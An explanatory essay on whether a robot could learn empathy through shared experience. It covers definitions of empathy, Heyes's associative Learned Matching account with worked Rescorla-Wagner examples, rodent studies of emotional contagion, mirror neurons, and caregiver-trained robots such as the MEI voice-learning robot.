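# Can a Robot Learn Empathy Through Shared Experience?

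## What empathy is and what learning it would mean

Empathy is the capacity to share, or at least understand, what someone else is feeling. People seem to acquire a good part of it by living through events together, and some roboticists think a machine could too. *Towards Artificial Empathy* (Asada, 2014) proposed a research programme based on this idea, called affective developmental robotics. Developmental roboticists build robots that acquire abilities in stages, through interactions modelled on a child's, instead of writing out the robot's response to each situation in advance, as a more traditional designer would. Whether this approach could produce empathy depends on what the word means, and it covers several things that even a small accident can show to be separate.

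A boy named Sam falls off a swing, lands on his knee and cries. His four-year-old friend Mia is watching. A small robot with a camera and a microphone stands next to her.

Mia may burst into tears because she automatically comes to feel what Sam is feeling, without necessarily knowing why. Psychologists call this emotional contagion. She may instead feel a pang of hurt that matches Sam's, that his hurt has caused, and that she recognises as being about him. This is full affective empathy, which differs from contagion because it includes the self-other distinction, the ability to tell that a feeling one has caught belongs to someone else. Or Mia may feel nothing much and still understand that Sam is in pain, and perhaps that he minds the older boys having seen him fall more than he minds the knee. This is cognitive empathy, and it can take some working out. In *Read my lips*, the neuropsychologist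 Skye McDonald gives the example of a friend who interviews for two jobs and gets one of them. To know whether to be pleased or sorry, you need to know what the friend was hoping for.

Finally, Mia may run to fetch Sam's father because she wants Sam to be better off. This is empathic concern, which many authors call sympathy, and it does not require her to feel what Sam feels. In *The Nature of Empathy*, Spaulding, Svetlova and Read distinguish feeling for a person from feeling with them. They give the example of someone who is angry on behalf of an assault victim when the victim is only frightened or sad. Concern also differs from being upset oneself. A child who is upset enough by Sam's crying may cover her ears and leave.

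A person can have difficulty with one kind of empathy but not another. *Empathy* (Cuff, Brown and colleagues, 2014), a review of how researchers use the term, cites evidence that autistic people often have difficulty with cognitive empathy but average levels of affective empathy. People with psychopathy show the opposite pattern and can use their good understanding of victims to manipulate them. The review also stresses that the two kinds interact heavily in most people. Still, a robot that had one kind of empathy would not necessarily have the others.

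### The definition most researchers share

Cuff and colleagues collected forty-three definitions of empathy. In *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes states the majority view, which is that an agent's response is empathic if a target's emotion causes it and it matches that emotion. Both conditions are necessary. If Sam falls and his distress makes Mia laugh, his feeling has caused hers, but the two do not match. If the chain of a swing snaps with a bang and both children scream, their feelings match, but the bang caused both.

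De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, set a stricter standard with four conditions: (1) the empathiser is in an emotional state, (2) the state has the same form as the other person's, (3) observing or imagining the other person's state caused it, and (4) the empathiser knows that the other person is its source. A person who works out that you are anxious but stays calm fails the first condition, a person who is sorry for you because you are jealous fails the second, and a baby who cries because other babies are crying may well fail the fourth. How close the match must be is unsettled. Cuff and colleagues think a definition can require only similarity, since people misjudge each other's emotions and even their own. They also leave helping out of the definition, because someone can empathise without helping, for instance when stepping in would be dangerous.

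*Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) offers two counterexamples to the view that empathy requires matching emotions. In the first, Peter is furious about treatment that Anne considers fair enough, and she feels sorry for him without being angry herself. In the second, an anaesthetist sees fear in a patient's face and calms the patient without being afraid. Newen and colleagues count both as empathy. Instead of defining empathy strictly, they profile each species by how well it registers another's emotional state, situation and thoughts, how flexibly it responds, and how well it coordinates with others.

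Some of this disagreement is about labels, since a defender of the matching definition can classify Anne's case as empathic concern and the anaesthetist's as cognitive empathy. But the choice of definition affects whether a robot counts as a candidate for empathy. A machine that detects crying and softens its voice already meets the minimal condition that Newen and colleagues set for a candidate case, because it registers another's emotional state and reacts in a way that depends on it. Under the majority definition, the same machine is not a candidate until it has some emotion that could match Sam's. The majority definition is more useful here because it includes the part of empathy that is hardest to build.

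### Two systems

Heyes attributes empathic responses to two systems. The first, Empathy1, appears early in human development and exists in many other animals. Its trigger can be a grimace, a scream, the sight of a knee hitting the ground, or a spoken account that makes the listener imagine these things. Mia's face tightens and her heart speeds up, which brings her body closer to the state of Sam's, though she may not notice it. Heyes calls this response automatic because it is fast, takes little mental effort and hardly depends on her intentions.

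Empathy2 develops later and is under deliberate control. Through it, Mia evaluates the bodily response produced by Empathy1 in light of the circumstances, such as whether Sam is really hurt or playing, whether he is a friend, and what else she wants to do. This evaluation may include a chain of explicit thoughts (he is frightened, I am frightened, I am frightened because he is). It can strengthen or weaken the first response, and it can prompt an action. In Heyes's scheme, Empathy1 alone produces emotional contagion, while a response that also involves Empathy2 is what she calls empathic understanding.

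Heyes leaves open whether Empathy2 can work alone, so that a person reasons their way into a matching feeling, but thinks this is rare for three reasons. First, sensors on the face and arms, and measurements of heart rate, breathing and sweat, detect quick, unintended matching responses to other people's expressions, postures and voices. Second, a pooled analysis of brain scans found a common set of areas active in empathic responses whether or not the task encouraged people to think about the situation. Third, recordings of the brain's electrical activity show a response to another person's pain after about 140 milliseconds, even when experimenters distract the participants.

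De Vignemont and Singer are less sure that the first response is automatic. They describe an experiment in which volunteers played a trust game against two of the experimenters' confederates, one fair and one unfair, and then watched each receive painful stimulation. When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed activity in brain areas that also respond to one's own pain. When the unfair player was in pain, the men showed no such activity. Instead, they showed more activity in areas associated with reward, and the increase correlated with the desire for revenge they reported afterwards. The men's brains may have produced the matching response and then suppressed it, or an evaluation of the player may have prevented the response from starting. De Vignemont and Singer concluded that the brain-imaging studies of the time could not distinguish these possibilities. The finding at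 140 milliseconds favours the automatic view but does not settle the question, and Heyes herself allows that inattention can weaken an automatic response at the input stage.

On either account, matching and weighing-up are separate mechanisms, and an engineer could build one without the other. Neither guarantees kindness, because the action that Empathy2 triggers may comfort the target or, as Heyes says, thwart and disturb him. A robot with both mechanisms would still need a reason to want Sam's knee to stop hurting.

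### What "a robot learns empathy" can mean

In the weakest sense, the robot learns empathy if it comes to behave empathically. For example, it turns to Sam, lowers its voice and says that the fall must have hurt. An observer can check this, and machines already manage it in particular settings. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026), a review of thirty years of such systems, describes a virtual health counsellor with an expressive face and voice that people strongly preferred to a neutral version and to plain text. The review also says that today's language models give responses that fit the context and imitate emotional understanding.

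In a stronger sense, the robot would have internal states that function as empathy. Sam's distress would put it into a state like the one it enters when things go badly for the robot itself, and that state would redirect its attention and change what it does next. Testing for this would require examining the system's internals. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports such an examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, which found internal representations of emotion concepts. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, suggests these might arise because training pushes a model to act like a human-like character, and machinery that emulates aspects of human psychology may develop naturally as a result. A representation of fear is not necessarily empathy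 in this second sense, since Mia too can represent Sam's fear without being in any such state. It would count if another's fear caused it and it then affected the system's behaviour as the system's own fear would.

The strongest meaning of empathy is that the robot feels something. Lim and Yalçin imagine a person who asks, "Do you really feel sorry?" after her robot says it is sorry about her bad day. There is no agreed test for whether it does, and people also dispute whether anything short of feeling should be called empathy. Evidence for one meaning does not carry over to a stronger one. For example, a lookup table could produce the soft voice, so the voice doesn't show that the robot feels sorry.

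### The argument from shared experience

The case for a robot's learning empathy in the way that people do has four steps.

1. Humans acquire empathy through repeated situations that they share with others.
2. A robot can go through such situations, or train on examples of them.
3. The same training would build the same capacity in the robot.
4. So a robot can learn empathy.

"The same capacity" in step 3 is ambiguous in the way just described. The step requires little if the phrase means behaviour but a great deal if it means feeling, which no amount of success with behaviour would establish.

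"Training" can also refer to at least three processes. One is associative learning, in which a learner repeatedly experiences two events close together in time, the first predicting the second, and comes to respond to the first as it would to the second. Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned to salivate at a bell that predicted food. Heyes thinks the same general process builds Empathy1, a hypothesis she calls Learned Matching.

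In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A robot that scored points each time Sam stopped crying would learn to stop the crying, but it would earn the same points whether it comforted him or startled him into silence.

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then usually train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The model may have processed thousands of descriptions of children falling off swings without having been present at a fall.

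An engineer could also program the responses directly, as the designers of many earlier empathic agents did. Lim and Yalçin give a reason to prefer learning. A theme-park castle may have all the right towers, they say, but it would be more convincing if artisans had built it with the old techniques, and empathy may likewise seem more authentic when it develops through the kind of process that produces it in people. The analogy is open to doubt because robots can build on each other's learning, as Lim and Yalçin point out. An engineer could copy everything one robot had learned in a year at playgrounds into a new robot, which would then respond to Sam exactly as the first one does. If the second robot lacks nothing that matters, the shared experience mattered only as a way to produce those responses.

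Three objections bear on the argument, and each of them lands on a different step.

The objection from predisposition challenges step 1. A predisposition is whatever a learner has before the relevant experience. On a widely held view, humans inherit the tendency to respond to distress with distress, so shared situations only exercise an ability they already have. Spaulding and colleagues write that infants seem biologically predisposed to share the emotions of others. Heyes rejects an inherited matching mechanism, but she accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy between people, and her account needs a baby who can already feel distress and form associations. So even her version of step 1 requires a learner with some predispositions. The objection does not defeat the argument, because a designer can build predispositions into a robot, but someone has to specify what they are.

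The objection from embodiment applies to step 2. Embodiment here means having a body that senses, acts, and can suffer damage or run short of what it needs. When Mia watches Sam fall, she has a knee of her own and has probably scraped it. The robot was at the playground too, but if nothing that happened there could have hurt it, it is doubtful that it went through the same situation. McDonald argues that emotions involve muscles, heart rate and hormones, and that true empathy assumes a large overlap in experience. She also doubted that machines would manage judgements like the one about the two job interviews. Language models have since weakened that part of her case, but their success does not affect her point about the body.

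One reply to the objection is to give the robot something to lose. *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind* proposes starting with the robot's own pain and moving on to pain that it shares with others. Another reply is that the bodies need not be alike. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), two artificial agents with different bodies arrived at a shared set of emotion categories through an exchange resembling a naming game, in which players settle on common labels. The paper adds that human caregivers and infants do not have identical bodily states either. But agreement on categories is closer to cognitive empathy than to a matching feeling, so the second reply answers only part of the objection.

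The objection from emotional grounding applies to step 3, even if we grant that the robot has the situations and the body. Emotional grounding means connecting emotion words and expressions to the system's own states. Training might link Sam's cry to the word "hurt", and the word to a soothing sentence, without linking either to anything that goes wrong for the robot. This could happen even in a robot with damage sensors in its legs, if it learned everything it can say about pain from video. Its capacity would then differ from Mia's even if the two said the same words to Sam, because her word "hurt" is tied to her own scraped knees. Lim and Yalçin propose that the robot learn expressions and concepts from the people around it while connecting them to its own low-level physical states, such as a low battery or an overheated motor. The objection has little force against a claim about behaviour,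 which requires only the soothing sentence. It directly challenges the claim that the robot has states that function as empathy, and it is strongest against systems that have learned from text alone.

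## How shared situations connect another's emotion with one's own

Mia can catch Sam's distress only if something in her already connects the sound of his crying, or the look of his face, with her own distress. Learned Matching is Heyes's account of where such connections come from. She treats them as ordinary associations, like the one Pavlov's dogs formed between a bell and food, and thinks the process that forms them isn't specialized for emotions or for other people. It produces a form of empathy only because of the experiences it usually learns from.

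### How a link forms

Suppose that Mia, at four months old, is hungry. She feels her tense muscles, her fast heartbeat and the unpleasantness of hunger, and at about the same moment she sees her father's face crumple in imitation of hers. At first, the same face would leave her unmoved if he made it while she was content. But he keeps making it when she is upset, and each repetition strengthens the connection between the sight and her distress, until the sight alone can cause distress. A crumpled face then upsets Mia a little even when she has just eaten and the face is Sam's.

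Learning this connection requires both repetition and contingency, the term Cook, Bird and colleagues use in *Mirror neurons* for one event reliably predicting the other. If Mia's father frowned all day, she would see him frown as often when she was happy as when she was distressed, and she would learn little from his frowns.

### Where the pairings come from

Some pairings form without another person. When Mia cries, she hears crying while she feels distress. Heyes calls this self-stimulation and thinks it may explain why newborns cry when they hear other newborns. A clenched fist can be paired with a feeling in the same way, because a baby can see her own fist.

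Mia cannot see her own wince, and she cannot learn what it looks like from how it feels. Heyes therefore calls facial expressions, along with whole-body movements, perceptually opaque. To connect her distress with the look of a distressed face, Mia needs to see such a face while she is distressed. She could see her own in a mirror, but babies are rarely in front of a mirror when they are upset, so it usually has to be someone else's face.

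Sometimes two or more individuals respond to an event with the same emotion at the same time, which is called synchronous emotion. Heyes's example is a football crowd, where a fan sees other people wince when he is disappointed and punch the air when he is elated. The two children who screamed when the swing chain snapped were not empathising with each other, but on Heyes's account they were learning to, because each saw a frightened face while feeling frightened. She explains emotional contagion between people and dogs in the same way. A dog and its owner are startled by the same loud noises and cheered by the same visitors.

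At other times, a caregiver imitates an infant's expression of emotion without necessarily feeling the emotion. This is called affect mirroring. A father who makes a sad face when baby Mia cries may be calm, but she still sees a sad face when she is sad, which is all the link requires.

Caregivers seem to imitate babies often. Heyes cites a 1989 study by Uzgiris and colleagues in which Western infants spent about 65% of their waking hours face to face with caregivers. In a 1977 study by Pawlby, infant and caregiver matched each other's behaviour roughly once a minute during such contact, and the caregiver was the imitator in 79% of cases, or about 47 times an hour. Heyes gives no sample sizes. It is also unclear how many of the 47 imitations were of emotional expressions, because the rate covers all matching behaviour. But she cites work from the 1980s in which mothers imitated recognisable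 emotional expressions more often than other facial movements, such as twitches, and mirrored anger and sadness as well as happiness and surprise.

These figures counter the objection that babies lack the experience the theory needs, but they do not show that babies learn empathy from it. Heyes points to research in which the children of depressed mothers received less mirroring and were less empathic, but depression changes much else in a household, and mothers and children share genes. She also expects more contagion in cultures where adults mirror babies more. Her closest evidence is a survey of more than 100,000 people in 63 countries, in which people in collectivist cultures scored higher on empathic concern. Empathic concern is different from contagion, however, and Heyes calls for dedicated studies.

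### The learning rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple equation for how an association grows:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome, here the sight of a distressed face and Mia's own distress. ΔV is the change in V on a single trial. α and β, each between 0 and 1, represent how noticeable the cue is and how readily the outcome drives learning, and their product sets the speed of learning. λ is the greatest link strength that the outcome can support. The bracket therefore measures surprise, or how far the outcome differed from what the cue led Mia to expect. If she fully expected the outcome, V does not change.

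These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a child. Let αβ be 0.2, let V start at 0, and let λ be 1 whenever Mia is distressed while she sees a distressed face. V rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 on the first trial and by 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 on the second. After n such trials V equals 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.89 after ten. Now suppose that from the eleventh trial on, Mia sees distressed faces while she is enjoying herself, perhaps because some older children let her join in their teasing. We can represent her pleasure as λ = −1.

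| Trial | Mia's own state | λ | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distress | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | distress | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | distress | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | distress | 1 | 0.89 |
| 11 | pleasure | −1 | 0.51 |
| 12 | pleasure | −1 | 0.21 |
| 13 | pleasure | −1 | −0.03 |

Three mismatched trials undo ten matched ones. By the eleventh trial Mia strongly expects distress, so pleasure is a large surprise, and V drops by 0.38, nearly twice its biggest increase. If distressed faces had instead been paired with no strong feeling (λ = 0), V would have fallen only to about 0.46 after three trials. With more trials it would have approached zero without crossing it.

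Most children get a mixture of matching and mismatching trials. If a fraction p of the trials match, V stops changing on average when p(1 − V) + (1 − p)(−1 − V) = 0, which gives V = 2p − 1. A child with three matching experiences in every four would end up with V near 0.5. With an even split, V would average 0, and she would on average feel nothing in response to other people's distress.

In the full rule, unlike this version, the V inside the bracket is the total for all the cues present, which is how the rule captures contingency. If Mia is distressed in the kitchen as often without a frown as with one, the kitchen itself comes to predict her distress, leaving little surprise to strengthen the link between the frown and her distress.

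The illustration also makes unlearning look more complete than it is. Cook and colleagues describe rats that learned to expect an electric shock after a tone in a coconut-scented chamber, and then to expect food after the same tone in an aniseed-scented chamber. When they heard the tone back in the coconut chamber, or in a third chamber with a new scent, they froze again. Bownds (2021) reproduces the abstract of a study, with humans and rats, in which watching another's threat reaction also revived a fear response that the observer had learned first-hand and since lost. So a child who learns to enjoy others' distress on one playground may still have the older link and show it somewhere else.

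### Animals that had felt the shock themselves

If the link requires the learner's own distress, an animal that has never felt a particular pain should react less when another animal feels it. Experimenters can control a rat's history of pain but not a child's, so much of the direct evidence comes from rodents.

Church (1959), in *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, measured how often rats pressed a bar while another rat received electric shocks. At first they pressed less, but they soon got used to the other rat's shocks. Church then gave one group six one-second shocks, each after thirty seconds of shock to the other rat. These rats then pressed far less when the other rat was in pain, and the effect had faded but was still present ten days later. Rats whose own shocks were unrelated to the other rat's pain showed a smaller drop, and rats that had received no shocks showed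 none. The difference between the two shocked groups suggests that the rats had learned to associate the other rat's pain with their own, and were not just reacting to having been shocked.

Watanabe and Ono (1986), in *An experimental analysis of "empathic" response*, ran a similar comparison with pigeons that had learned a task for a reward. At first, all the birds worked less when a neighbour reacted to a shock, but this response gradually faded. It returned in birds that had since been shocked themselves, whether or not the experimenters had paired those shocks with the neighbour's pain, but not in birds that had not been shocked. When this last group later received unpaired shocks, the effect was less clear.

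In Church's paired group, the other rat's pain came just before the observer's own shock, so the observer may simply have learned that its turn was next. Atsak, Orre and colleagues avoided this problem in *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats* (2011) by giving the observers their shocks alone. Each pair of female cage-mates consisted of a witness and a demonstrator. Some witnesses received four one-second shocks, plus a reminder the next day, in a chamber with its own lighting, smell and wall pattern. A day after the reminder, each pair went into a different chamber with a clear, perforated divider. The demonstrator received five shocks of five seconds each through the floor, while the witness stood on a solid sheet and could see, hear and smell the demonstrator. In a control condition, a plastic floor also protected the demonstrator, so the device made its usual sounds but neither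 rat felt a shock.

Each group had eleven to fifteen rats. Witnesses that had felt shocks and were now watching another rat receive them froze (crouched without moving except to breathe) far more than witnesses in any other group. Witnesses with no history of shocks did not freeze significantly more than they had before the demonstrator's shocks began. Fear of the device's noise cannot explain the result, because experienced witnesses in the control condition heard the same device and did not freeze in this way. The witnesses also affected the demonstrators, which froze more beside an experienced witness than beside a naive one, although the shocks were identical.

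Atsak and colleagues suggest that self-stimulation built the link. While a rat is in pain from its own shocks, it hears itself squeak and run, hears the silence when it freezes, and smells its own reactions. Similar sounds and smells from a cage-mate can later bring back part of the same state. Researchers call this auto-conditioning because the animal produces the cues that train it. Sanders, Mayford and Jeste (2013), in *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice*, likewise found that mice froze at another's shocks only if they had been through something similar 24 hours earlier.

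A simpler explanation is sensitisation, in which pain leaves an animal jumpier about everything. A jumpy rat will react to a squealing neighbour even if it hasn't learned to associate the squeals with pain. *Response suppression to a distressed conspecific* (1980) reported evidence for both sensitisation and conditioning in rats, but no clear evidence that either process made the animals concerned about each other.

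Experiments since Heyes's 2018 article have tried to separate auto-conditioning from sensitisation. *Freezing displayed by others is a learned cue of danger* (Moita, 2020) describes the most successful attempt. Moita's group already knew that an experienced rat freezes when its cage-mate does because it hears the cage-mate's movements stop. If auto-conditioning is responsible, a rat should learn this response only by freezing during its own bad experience. Andreia Cruz, the study's first author, described the test in SciTechDaily. Rats that froze after a mild shock later treated another rat's freezing as a threat, but rats that the experimenters removed from the box right after the shock, before they could freeze, did not. Both groups had felt the pain, so sensitisation from pain alone does not explain the difference.

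The evidence on squeaks is less clear. They should be an ideal cue, since a rat squeaks during a shock and seldom otherwise. In *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats*, Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues (2023) gave nineteen rats four shocks each, and every rat squeaked at every shock. Days later, the researchers played recorded squeaks to some of these rats and a scrambled version with a similar mix of frequencies to the others. The two groups froze about equally, as sensitisation would predict, but the rats that heard real squeaks made more ultrasonic distress calls, as auto-conditioning would predict.

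Packheiser and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of pain from those of squeaking. They used a laser that hurt the rats without making them squeak, and later a very mild shock. In each case, they played a recorded squeak in time with the pain for only some of the rats. The timing made no reliable difference, but neither procedure produced much fear of squeaks afterwards, because a stimulus weak enough to keep the rats quiet was too weak to teach them that fear. They suggest temporarily deafening rats during their own shocks as a better test.

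Heyes overstates the role of experience by writing that rodents show contagious fear only after receiving shocks themselves. Packheiser and colleagues note that even inexperienced observers freeze to some extent when the demonstrator receives many strong shocks. Atsak and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study in which naive mice froze a good deal. They suggest that more intense or more frequent shocks, or a difference between species or sexes, might explain why their own naive rats did not. They also expect even a rat that has never been shocked to have some weaker links, built by other frights, since their rats had been flown in from the United States and handled by strangers. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because no animal grows up without some distress.

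According to Packheiser and colleagues, naive observers rely mainly on sight, while experience of shocks makes animals more responsive to sound. The greater response to sound fits self-stimulation well, since a rat can hear itself squeak but cannot watch itself suffer. The reliance on sight does not fit, which suggests that naive animals' reactions have another source, perhaps frights they shared with cage-mates or an inherited sensitivity.

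It is also unclear which animals should set off the strongest response. Several researchers have found stronger contagion between familiar animals, and defenders of an inherited mechanism see this as a sign that the mechanism evolved for close relationships. Heyes replies that a rodent has shared most of its frights with its cage-mates, so Learned Matching predicts the same bias. Because both accounts predict this bias, finding it cannot decide between them. Hernandez-Lallement (2020) complicates both accounts by showing that rats used a preferred lever less when it also shocked a neighbour, whether or not they knew the neighbour. Earlier experience of pain strengthened the effect. But the rats were making a choice about food, and familiarity could still affect how much fear an animal catches.

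### How neurons come to mirror

Mirror neurons, which researchers discovered in monkeys in 1992, fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform a similar one. On the standard view, natural selection favoured them because they help animals understand each other's actions. Cook and colleagues argue that they come from the same kind of learning that makes a dog salivate at a bell. When an adult copies a baby sticking out her lips, some neurons in the baby's brain respond to the sight while others produce the movement. The connections between the two groups strengthen because they are active together and one group's activity predicts the other's. After enough repetitions, the sight alone makes the movement neurons fire.

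Some of the neurons that researchers have found are hard to explain as products of evolution. After experimenters had used tools to hand food to monkeys, they found neurons that fired when the monkeys watched someone grasp with pliers, a tool that monkeys' ancestors never needed to understand. Many of these neurons responded more strongly to the pliers than to a hand. Other neurons fire both when a monkey sees a person put food down and when the monkey itself picks food up, so they do not mirror the observed action in the ordinary sense. Cook and colleagues attribute both cases to the same learning process, since monkeys in a laboratory regularly see someone put food down just before they grasp it themselves.

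In people, a magnetic pulse over the motor part of the brain makes a muscle twitch, and the twitch is larger if the person is watching someone use the same muscle, such as one that moves a finger. Heyes cites experiments from 2011 and 2014 in which people repeatedly saw one action while performing another. Their mirror responses weakened and sometimes reversed, so that brain areas became more responsive to the sight of an action that didn't match. Cook and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mirror responses changed only when the action people saw predicted the action they performed. New links can also form quickly. Atsak and colleagues mention research in which five piano lessons were enough for the sound of a piano to activate parts of the brain involved in playing it.

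All of this concerns movement, but pain and disgust involve other regions, such as the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond both to a person's own feelings and to signs of the same feelings in others. Heyes thinks that these regions also acquire this property through learning, but she wrote that nobody had yet tested the idea. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, conclude that contagion in rodents depends on the cingulate, the insula and the amygdala, but this doesn't explain how the connections formed. The case that people learn to connect others' feelings with their own therefore rests mainly on behaviour.

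### Learning the wrong response

An associative learner links its own emotions to those it sees in others at the same time, whether or not they match. If Mia sees distressed faces while she is distressed, she learns to feel distress at them, and if she sees them while she is having a good time, she learns to enjoy them. Heyes attributes both links to the same process.

She relies on an experiment by Englis and colleagues (1982), who trained adults with one of two kinds of pairing. In congruent training, for example, participants experienced distress while watching a person in distress, whereas in incongruent training they experienced something pleasant while watching that person. The experimenters recorded participants' facial expressions and involuntary bodily responses and asked them how they felt. Congruent training increased empathic responses, and incongruent training reduced them. After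 just sixteen incongruent trials, participants' facial and bodily responses showed either indifference or what Englis and colleagues called "envious" and "sadistic" reactions.

In Heyes's account, this is the clearest demonstration that experience can change an adult's emotional responses to other people. But it is a single study from 1982, and Heyes cites no replication. The laboratory may also have made the reversal look easier than it would be in everyday life, since participants could have learned that one person's smile was a bad sign for them in that room, then stopped responding to it that way once they left. The rats that resumed freezing in the coconut chamber suggest this could happen.

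Doctors may be an example outside the laboratory. In a 2010 study, doctors' brains responded less than other people's to the sight of pain only 110 milliseconds after it appeared, and other research has found that empathy declines during medical training. Heyes explains this as relearning. Trainees see many people in pain while they are concentrating and feel no distress themselves. In the rule's terms, this is a long run of trials with λ near zero. Alternatively, doctors may have learned to direct their attention elsewhere, which would weaken the response without changing the link.

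Synchronous emotion can go wrong in the same way. When his team scores, a happy football fan sees fellow supporters looking happy and opposing fans looking miserable. Over a season, he would learn to share his fellow supporters' feelings and to enjoy the opposing fans' misery. The learning process works normally in both cases. Evolution could have made the second lesson less likely by making links between matching emotions easier to learn than links between mismatched ones. Heyes looked for evidence of such a bias and found none, and the speed of the change in the 1982 experiment is evidence against a strong one.

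An animal can correctly match another's emotion and still not act kindly. In *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2024) pooled experiments on rodents and found that animals that had witnessed another's fear tended to avoid company. Avoidance is a reasonable response for a rat that has caught its neighbour's fear.

For a robot, the pairing of its own states with other people's expressions would matter as much as the learning rule. If it registered something bad whenever it fell over in a playground, and the children laughed each time, it would learn to feel bad at the sound of laughter, even though it shared those situations with them. If someone always recharged it while a child was crying, it would come to find the crying pleasant.

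## Robots that learned to match emotions from a caregiver

Between about 2005 and 2015, roboticists in Japan and the United States used robots to recreate a version of what happens between baby Mia and her father. A person reacted to the robot, or to something near it, with a facial expression or tone of voice, and the robot learned from the pairing of that reaction with what prompted it. These robots are old by the standards of robotics, but Lim and Yalçin still took their examples of learned empathy from them in 2026.

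### A robot baby and a mirroring parent

In *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting*, Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007) modelled affect mirroring with an infant robot and a human caregiver. The robot's internal state was a position on a map with two axes, unpleasant to pleasant and sleepy to aroused, similar to the map of human emotions that the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980. Laughter and a contented smile both belong on the pleasant side, with laughter closer to the aroused end. External events moved the robot's position on the map, and its facial expression changed accordingly.

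A round of training with a frown would go like this:

1. Something happens that moves the robot's internal state towards the unpleasant end.
2. The robot's face shows the expression that its designers assigned to that state.
3. The caregiver sees the frown and frowns back, perhaps with some exaggeration.
4. The robot's camera picks up the caregiver's face, and the robot uses stored information to classify it as a frown.
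5. The robot strengthens the link between that class of face and its current state.

The last step used Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. In its simplest form the rule is

Δw = ηxy

where w is the strength of the connection, x is the activity of the unit for "frown", y is the activity of the unit for the unpleasant state, and η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1 and both units are fully active (x = y = 1), each round adds 0.1 to the link.

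After training, the robot responded to a person's laughter, smile or frown with a matching expression and a matching internal state, as Heyes reports. The caregiver's face changed the robot's state, and the state then changed the robot's face. A machine that only copied faces could skip the state altogether, so the detour is what makes this a model of emotional contagion and more than a model of mimicry. (Watanabe and colleagues call the response sympathy, but it doesn't involve wanting the caregiver to be better off.)

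Neither Heyes nor Asada, who also describes the experiment, says how many caregivers took part, how many rounds the robot needed or how often it got the expression wrong. Their accounts support the claim that the procedure can work, but they don't show how fast or how reliably. They also don't mention the internal state doing anything except changing the robot's face. If a robot moves to the unpleasant end of its map and only frowns, its state is unpleasant mainly in the sense that someone gave it that label.

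### MEI and the comforting voice

MEI, short for multimodal emotional intelligence, learned from voices. Adults talk to babies in an exaggerated sing-song that researchers call motherese. Developmental psycholinguists have found at least four melodies in it across languages, for approval, prohibition, comfort and getting attention. In Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016), the roboticist Angelica Lim writes that until about three months, babies mostly hear comfort, which has vocal patterns like those of sadness. Praise, which sounds like happiness, starts at around six months. Prohibition, which sounds like anger, becomes more common at around nine months, when babies typically begin to crawl and get into trouble.

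Lim and Okuno (2014), in *The MEI Robot*, asked how a learner could recognise the same emotion in a voice and in a walk. They described each voice by its speed, intensity, irregularity and extent, which they call SIRE. These features also apply to movement, since footsteps, like speech, can be fast or slow and even or uneven. A model trained only on voices recognised happiness, sadness and fear in the way people walked. When MEI used the same model to control its speech, gestures and walk, people could reliably recognise happiness and sadness in them.

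This result matters for Learned Matching because Heyes thinks that a baby needs other people in order to connect her own feelings with whole-body movements. MEI suggests that if a baby has learned what distress sounds like from her own crying, and if distressed movement has a similar rhythm, she may recognise some of that movement without learning it separately. But MEI's designers chose the four features that made voices and walks comparable, and a baby would need to inherit or discover something similar.

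The first experiments dealt with recognising and expressing emotion. In a second set, published in 2015, MEI also had a bodily state to connect with the voices it heard. Its designers called this state either "flourishing" or "distress" and based it on battery or temperature. Lim explains in Robohub that a robot flourishes when its battery, motors and other parts are working and its core temperature is normal, much as a baby does when she is fed, rested and healthy. A low battery or a hot motor means distress. A noise loud enough to overload the microphones or a light too bright for the camera could also cause distress.

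Human caregivers spoke to MEI in the melodies of comfort and approval. The robot synchronised its voice and movements with theirs in real time. Meanwhile, it trained statistical models of the voices and associated them with its bodily state. The 2014 version of MEI used Gaussian mixtures, which describe a body of data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. For a voice with features x, such a model of distress would be

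p(x | distress) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

Here N is a bell-shaped cluster centred at μₖ with spread Cₖ, and wₖ is that cluster's share of the data. A robot with a second model for flourishing can compare the two. Suppose the distress model gives a new voice a value of 0.6 and the flourishing model gives it 0.2. If both states are equally common, the probability of distress is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

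After the interactions, MEI associated happy voices it had not heard before with flourishing 90% of the time, and sad voices with distress 84% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50% if flourishing and distress were the only possible answers. MEI's designers described it as the first system to recognise emotion in adult voices after training only on motherese. Looking back on the project, Lim and Yalçin don't give the number of caregivers or test voices, so it is hard to know how well the results would hold for other speakers.

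After MEI had heard calls for attention, it could also recognise fear in adult voices. A father who calls "Look!" to his baby usually isn't afraid, so the robot must have benefited from a similarity between the two sounds. Similarly, MEI learned to link sad voices with distress because people sound sad when they comfort a baby, whether or not they feel sad.

Mia's father speaks softly to her when she is upset, and if this works, she calms down. His voice therefore accompanies her distress but also predicts relief, so an associative learner could come to find it soothing. Soft speech doesn't recharge a flat battery, so a robot in MEI's position could learn to associate the voice with distress without learning that relief follows.

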